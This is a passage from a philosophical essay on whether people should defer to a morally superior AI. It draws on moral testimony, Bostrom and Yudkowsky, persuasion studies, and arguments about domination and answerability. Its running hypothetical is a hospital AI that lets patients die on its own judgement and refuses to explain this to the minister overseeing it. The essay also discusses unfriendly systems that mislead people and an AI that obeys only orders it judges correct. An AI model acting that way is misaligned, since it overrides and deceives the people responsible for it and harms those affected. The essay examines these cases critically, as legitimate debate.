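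McGrath calls this *pure* moral deference, because the husband and wife know the same facts about farms and animals, and he relies only on her moral judgement. Deference is impure, and much less strange, when the other person knows more facts or is less biased. For example, a student may accept a historian's view of which Nazi was worst because the historian knows what each of them did. The minister can likewise ask the system whether the patients had an infection and how many people it would have killed, then decide for herself whether that justified letting them die. She would need pure deference only if she knew all the relevant facts and still disagreed with the system.

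Deferring to someone else's moral judgment may seem strange because there are no moral facts for anyone to be an expert on. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that we find it odd to defer to someone no better placed than we are to find the answer. In one of its examples, John slaps a colleague for interpreting his question uncharitably, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible. We assume John could have judged this as well as she could. If that is why his excuse sounds bad, the example gives us no reason to refuse to defer to a superior agent. We would still need grounds for thinking that its superiority extends to morality.

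The philosopher Alison Hills thinks we have reason to judge moral questions for ourselves. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several possible objections to trusting what others tell us about morality, including that we should try to gain and use "moral understanding" instead. On her view, as *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises it, this is the ability to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Accepting a verdict does not give us this ability. A nurse who has learned only that she should tell patients the truth may not know what to do when a confused old man keeps asking where his dead wife is.

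But ignoring a reliable judge would not give the nurse moral understanding either. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad. Robert Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion. It is better to know a moral truth for yourself, just as it is better to be able to swim than to need a lifebelt. But if you can't work it out for yourself without great sacrifice, perhaps you should almost always defer, because otherwise you may do something wrong.

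David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that we are sometimes morally required to defer to an expert because we have a duty, at least when other things are equal, to minimise our risk of acting wrongly. In one of his examples, a man notices that he keeps supporting wars and later deciding that they were unjustified, while a friend usually judges them correctly from the start. If he trusts his own judgement about the next war rather than his friend's, he takes an unnecessary risk with other people's lives.

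Enoch's argument is convincing when we know who the expert is, but the minister doesn't. Suppose she judges hard moral questions correctly 70% of the time. A friendly system would give her the right answer 95% of the time, and an unfriendly one 20% of the time, because it often gains by misleading her. She should then defer only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the system is friendly. Deferring would make her right about 88% of the time if she is 90% sure, as she was before the deaths, but only about 43% of the time if she is 31% sure, as she was after them on the original figures.

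### The credentials problem

Someone who knows no astronomy can test an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by going outside at the right time. McGrath's examples are a weather app, which we can check by looking for rain, and a cobbler, whose skill we can judge by wearing his shoes. She thinks ethics offers no check as independent as these. The utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree about a great deal, and we have to use our own moral judgement to decide which of them is more reliable.

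Philosophers call the difficulty of recognising a better moral judge the credentials problem. A person with terrible moral judgement will probably choose an adviser who shares her mistakes, and then become more confident because they agree. It is easier to choose whom to ask for directions, because even someone with a terrible sense of direction can notice whose directions get her home.

We might look at qualifications instead. Singer suggests that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath objects that students who paid attention in an introductory philosophy course would nearly qualify. Professors of moral philosophy meet the criteria fully and still contradict one another, which means many of them must be wrong. A superintelligence could easily meet every one of Singer's criteria, but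 the minister would learn little from that about whether its verdict on the ward was right.

McGrath thinks we can get some evidence of moral expertise, though it is less direct than the evidence a correctly predicted eclipse gives of expertise in astronomy. Suppose you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and after more thought or experience you have usually come to agree with her. You then have some reason to think she is right about the questions on which you still disagree.

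We can apply the same idea to history. Jeremy Bentham argued early on that animal suffering matters, and John Stuart Mill argued early on that women should have equal rights. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath accepts that such a record counts in favour of utilitarianism. But we would also have to compare the records of other theories, and a theory that was right early about some questions may still be wrong about others. Utilitarianism in its simplest form also seems to imply that it is right for a surgeon to kill a healthy man for his organs.

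We might also judge moral advice by its results. If people who follow an adviser stop quarrelling with their families and feel less ashamed of themselves, perhaps her advice was good. Results like these are easier to see than moral truth, but people who act rightly don't always live better than people who don't. An honest witness may lose his job for testifying against his employer, and a slave owner may live very comfortably. An adviser might also improve people's lives because she understands psychology, without being any better than they are at telling right from wrong.

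McGrath suggests that if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might find it easier to identify the experts. Agreement among several AI systems may be weaker evidence of expertise if their developers trained them on much the same writing and rewarded them for similar answers, because the systems could then easily agree on the same mistake.

### Having the AI work out what is right

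In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reasons that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion "whenever feasible". He applies this to an AI's goals in his "moral rightness" proposal, under which the makers would give the system the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leave it to find out what that is, rather than giving it a moral theory to follow. Such a system might correct its makers' moral mistakes. A machine built in 1700 to follow its makers' moral opinions, for example, might have protected slavery for ever.

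The makers would still have to check that the system meant the same thing by "right" as they did. If it had misunderstood the word, it could sincerely pursue the wrong goal. They would also need a fallback in case there are no moral truths of the kind it was looking for.

Even if a system reliably did what was morally right, we might hate the result. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right act is whichever produces the most pleasure. The system might then turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. He therefore also considers having the system serve our wishes as long as it does nothing morally impermissible. If morality doesn't always demand the best possible result, this might let us keep our own galaxy even if the universe would contain more pleasure without us.

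In 2004, Yudkowsky published an alternative called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were, and would act on those wishes where they agreed. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside it. If the diamond is in box B, a helper who understands what Fred wants will give him box B.

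Fred can open the box and see that the helper was right. It is much harder to check a prediction about what we would value after a lot of learning and reflection. The minister may believe that no hospital should ever sacrifice one patient to save others. A better-informed version of her might keep or give up this belief, and she can't tell which by examining her present opinions.

The designers of such a system would also have to decide whose wishes to include, how far to improve them, and how much agreement to require. Including children or animals, rather than only living adults, might change the result. If the improved wishes didn't agree, the system would have little to act on.

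Coherent extrapolated volition and moral rightness would give nearly the same results if Yudkowsky is correct that "right" refers to a standard our best arguments would lead us towards. The results could differ if there are moral truths that even our improved selves would miss or not care about. An agent following coherent extrapolated volition would then repeat our errors, while one following moral rightness might bring about outcomes that no version of us wanted.

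Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would preview the outcome and could only accept or veto it. The judge might catch an obvious disaster but could easily approve one of Armstrong's siren worlds. People would still need other evidence that the makers had built the system they intended.

### Can people recognise a wiser answer?

Both proposals would be safer if people could recognise moral judgement better than their own. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a method that depends on this ability. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they defined values as criteria we use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, wanting somewhere quiet enough for a close conversation might be a value in this sense, but needing the restaurant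 to be open isn't.

A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It summarised what mattered to each person on "values cards". Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in a given situation. The researchers combined these comparisons into a "moral graph", in which each link points from one value to another that people judged wiser in the same context.

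Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although the researchers had not told anyone whom to treat as an expert.

This gives some support to the view that people can recognise moral insight without already having it. But a fair process can still give the wrong answer, as when a fair trial convicts an innocent man. The women may also have contributed knowledge of what it is like to face the decision, which would make this partly a case of impure deference. And the participants were judging other people's values, which the chatbot had helped put into words, so we can't tell how they would have responded to a mind far superior to theirs.

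Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on such a graph to later work. In 2025 all three helped write *Full-Stack Alignment*, which argues for building richer accounts of human values into institutions as well as AI systems. This broadens the proposal but doesn't show that the values at the top of the graph were wiser.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues studied how people rate moral advice from an AI. They took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them too. About 900 Americans rated the advice, and on average they found the AI's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

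The study measured *perceived* expertise, the term used in its title. The raters had no list of correct answers, and if they had used such ratings to choose an adviser, they would have faced the credentials problem again. A reader may prefer an answer because it is clearer, kinder or closer to her own view, but none of these makes it more likely to be right about a hard case. Still, the study shows that many people may be willing to defer to an AI about morality before anyone has established that they should.

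### Why persuasion is weak evidence of truth

The minister might decide to trust the system only if it can convince her by argument. This seems better than taking its word, because she would be judging the reasons herself. But AI systems have become very good at convincing people. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

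If a champion debater can win whether she argues for or against a motion, her victory is weak evidence about whether the motion is true. Suppose an ordinary colleague would convince a minister of 60% of the true moral claims he argued for and 20% of the false ones. If the minister starts undecided about a claim and he convinces her, she should be about 75% confident that it is true. A superb persuader might convince her of 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, so being convinced by it should raise her confidence only from 50% to 53%. She will probably feel much surer than that, because feeling sure is part of being convinced.

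There is some evidence that persuasiveness and accuracy can conflict. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. The study was about politics, but it suggests that developers who reward a system for changing people's minds may get a less truthful one.

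This also weakens McGrath's suggestion that we learn to trust a friend by repeatedly coming to agree with her. That record is evidence of good judgement if the friend is only ordinarily persuasive, but if a system could have persuaded us of either view, our agreement may be evidence only of its skill. The minister could test this by having the system argue for some conclusions she knows are false, in front of colleagues who don't know which ones are false. If it convinces them nearly as often as when it argues for true conclusions, she should give little weight to being convinced herself.

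### How much moral competence do AI systems have now?

If persuasion and popularity are poor evidence, we might ask what abilities produce an AI's moral advice. Two papers from 2026 take different views of present systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think the best of them can reason well and "reflect capably" on moral questions. But they don't think these systems have what the philosopher John Rawls called the two moral powers, which are a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes a life good. They argue that designers might soon be able to build a system with both powers, and that it would not need to feel anything to have them.

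Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more wary of inferring abilities from what a system writes. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for our tendency to see a mind behind fluent text, as we see faces in clouds. A system that converses sensibly for longer may only strengthen this impression. They consider it deeply problematic to treat an AI as a trusted expert when we don't yet know whether it has the abilities we attribute to it.

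The papers disagree mainly about how much credit good moral reflection deserves, and less about whether present systems are full moral agents. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar treat it as a real ability, though not a sufficient one, while Freire and colleagues want evidence about what produces it. The system might not need a sense of justice to be a useful adviser to the minister, just as a weather app doesn't need to feel rain to predict it. But we trust the app because we have seen the rain it predicted. Where we can't check a system's answers this way, we need to know more about how it reaches them, and the doubts Freire and colleagues raise matter more.

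Deferring to a reliable system could also do harm in the long term. The legal philosopher Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, worries that if we leave moral questions to machines, our "moral muscles" may weaken until we can no longer question our own practices. We would then be worse at noticing if the machine went wrong. Delacroix suggests designing advisory systems that regularly jolt people out of their moral habits. The hospital system might show the minister a complaint from a patient whom the usual rules had served badly, and ask what she would do before giving its own opinion. This argument is speculative, but it gives us a reason to prefer advice that exercises our judgement.

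### Being right and having the right to rule

Even if the minister somehow became certain that the system was right about the ward, she could still object to its making the decision alone and then refusing to explain it. Her objection is about answerability, an agent's duty to justify its use of power to those subject to it, in terms they can assess.

People often accept a better judge's opinion without giving the judge power over them. You may fully believe a doctor who says you need an operation, but she can't operate if you refuse. Philosophers of religion have asked whether even God's superiority gives him authority over us. Nicholas Hadsell agrees with Mark Murphy that God's power, knowledge and goodness are not enough, and suggests that God has authority because he is our parent. Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, replies that a parent is the wrong model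 for God's relationship with mature people, which he thinks is based on a covenant. The hospital system is not our parent, and the nearest thing it has to a covenant is the terms on which the country put it in charge of hospitals. Those terms presumably did not allow it to abandon patients in secret.

Toni Alimi argues in *Divine domination* (2025) that unchecked power can be unjust even if its holder is good. He starts with the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A kind slave owner might interfere with his slaves only to help them, but he still dominates them because they depend entirely on his staying kind.

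1. God's relationship with humans is one of domination.
2. Relationships of domination are unjust.

It follows that God's relationship with humans is unjust. Alimi finds this complaint in the Book of Job, where Job loses his children, property and health. Job objects that God is both his accuser and his judge, and that he has no higher court to appeal to. Nobody can overpower God, remove him or escape his power.

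A believer might answer that a perfectly good God would never use this power wrongly. Alimi replies that even a perfectly good God might act against a particular person's interests for someone else's benefit. If skeptical theists are right about God's unseen reasons, Job can't predict when this will happen. Someone who thinks God is perfectly good will also find it hard to protest, because she must assume that God was right.

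Alimi also does not think God's greatness justifies his domination. He borrows the Eloi and the Morlocks, two species descended from humans, from H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine*, and supposes that the Eloi are nobler and more intelligent. He argues that it would still be unjust for the Eloi to enslave the Morlocks if the Morlocks could recognise mistreatment and complain about it.

The comparison with slavery is less persuasive in one respect, because a slave owner can free his slaves, whereas a God who is all-powerful by nature can't give up the power to interfere with us. We may doubt that a relationship is unjust if the stronger party never misuses its power and could not give it up. Alimi answers that creating humans might then have been good on the whole but still morally tragic. Someone who thinks an arrangement is unjust only if a better one was possible will probably not accept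 this.

That reply doesn't help the makers of a superintelligence, because they do have alternatives. They can let people contest its decisions or switch it off, or they can choose not to put it in charge. Alimi notes that we don't usually regard parents as dominating their children when laws and institutions protect the children from abuse. Similar protections might stop a powerful AI from dominating us, but only if they would still work when it disagreed with us. A court, for example, would offer little protection if the AI obeyed only the orders it thought were correct.

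Explanation alone would not solve this problem. A dictator who gives an honest reason for every decree still dominates people who can't reject any of them. But people can't contest a decision well without knowing the reason for it, so by not explaining its decision about the ward, the system also deprives the minister of much of her power to object.

### The oven of Akhnai

A story in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and discussion, describes people refusing to defer to an authority they have strong reason to think is right. The rabbis are arguing about whether an oven built from separate pieces with sand between them can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says it can't and gives every argument he knows, but the others reject them all.

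Eliezer then turns to miracles. He says that if the law agrees with him, a carob tree will prove it, and the tree moves a hundred cubits. The rabbis answer that a carob tree proves nothing. A stream flows backwards and the walls of the study hall begin to lean, but the rabbis are still not convinced. Finally a voice from heaven declares that the law always agrees with Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua replies by quoting Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi later explains that God already gave the Torah at Sinai, and that it includes the instruction to follow the majority. According to the prophet Elijah, God laughed at Joshua's reply and said that his children had defeated him.

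The rabbis are surely right about the tree. Moving it shows great power, but it isn't evidence about the oven. The heavenly voice is a stronger challenge because it comes from the author of the law. Joshua replies that the decision no longer belongs to heaven, without claiming that the voice is mistaken. On this reading, an agent that knows the right answer may leave a question to people who have to settle it by reasons they can examine, and should then accept their answer.

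This resembles the solution Alimi thinks theists might need, in which God gives humans some power to block his interference. It also has limits, because the dispute is about an oven rather than whether people live or die, and the rabbis' authority comes from a text they believe God gave them. Afterwards, the rabbis burn everything Eliezer had declared pure and expel him from the community, and his grief brings disasters on the world. The Talmud tells the story while discussing the harm people do with words. So a majority that gives its reasons can still treat someone unjustly, and a system that submits to human decisions may have to allow terrible ones.

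Some people think an advanced AI would be too godlike for us to overrule. Gregory Kaebnick discusses this attitude in *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, a Hastings Center essay about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. A founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, had said that AI "displaces God". Kaebnick replies by putting AI in God's place in the Euthyphro dilemma. Many believers think God and goodness are inseparable, but nobody has a similar reason to think this about AI, which could easily choose something bad. He argues that even if AI became like a god, we should still pursue what is good and not simply whatever it chose.

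Kaebnick separates the claim that nobody can stop AI from the claim that we should celebrate it. If nobody could stop it, the sensible response might be to flee. He concludes that blind acceptance is dangerous and that we need to regulate and understand AI instead. This is good advice while we can still regulate an AI, but it doesn't cover the case where an AI is right and we can't understand why.

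### When an explanation would cost lives

The best reply to a demand for explanations is that people may die during the wait. Suppose the system discovers a way to prevent an epidemic that will otherwise kill 100 people a day. If a committee takes a week to understand the plan before approving it, 700 people will die. Their families might reasonably ask why the committee's understanding mattered more than those lives. Someone who thinks only results matter will see no value in the delay unless it makes a better decision more likely.

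A committee overseeing a system that is a better moral judge often has good reason to insist on a full explanation of the system's decisions, because the committee might find a mistake or discover that the system is not friendly. But if the system is right and everyone has excellent evidence that it is reliable, insisting on a full explanation would be hard to defend, just as it would be hard to defend asking paramedics to justify each step before they restart someone's heart.

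When we authorise people in advance to act in emergencies, we still expect them to keep records and answer questions afterwards. A country could do the same for an AI by publishing rules on when it may act before explaining itself, what it must report, and who can stop it. People would then have had some say over its power, even if they couldn't assess every decision in time. This would work best for actions that people can reverse, such as closing a road, and worst for those they can't, such as letting patients die.

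A harder case would be a reason that no human could understand even with unlimited time. The agent might still tell people what the action was for, how sure it was, and what they should expect to see if it was right. Experts could check parts of the reasoning, and people could compare the agent's forecasts with what happened. This would not fully justify the action, so someone who believes that those with power must always justify its use to everyone subject to it would have to forgo some of the benefits of a superior agent. Someone less strict might accept a partial explanation when there is very strong evidence that the agent is reliable and people have agreed to the arrangement.

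The hospital system can't give this reply about the ward. It had time to say something before the patients died, and it has had plenty of time since. Telling the minister what the deaths were for would not have delayed anyone's treatment.
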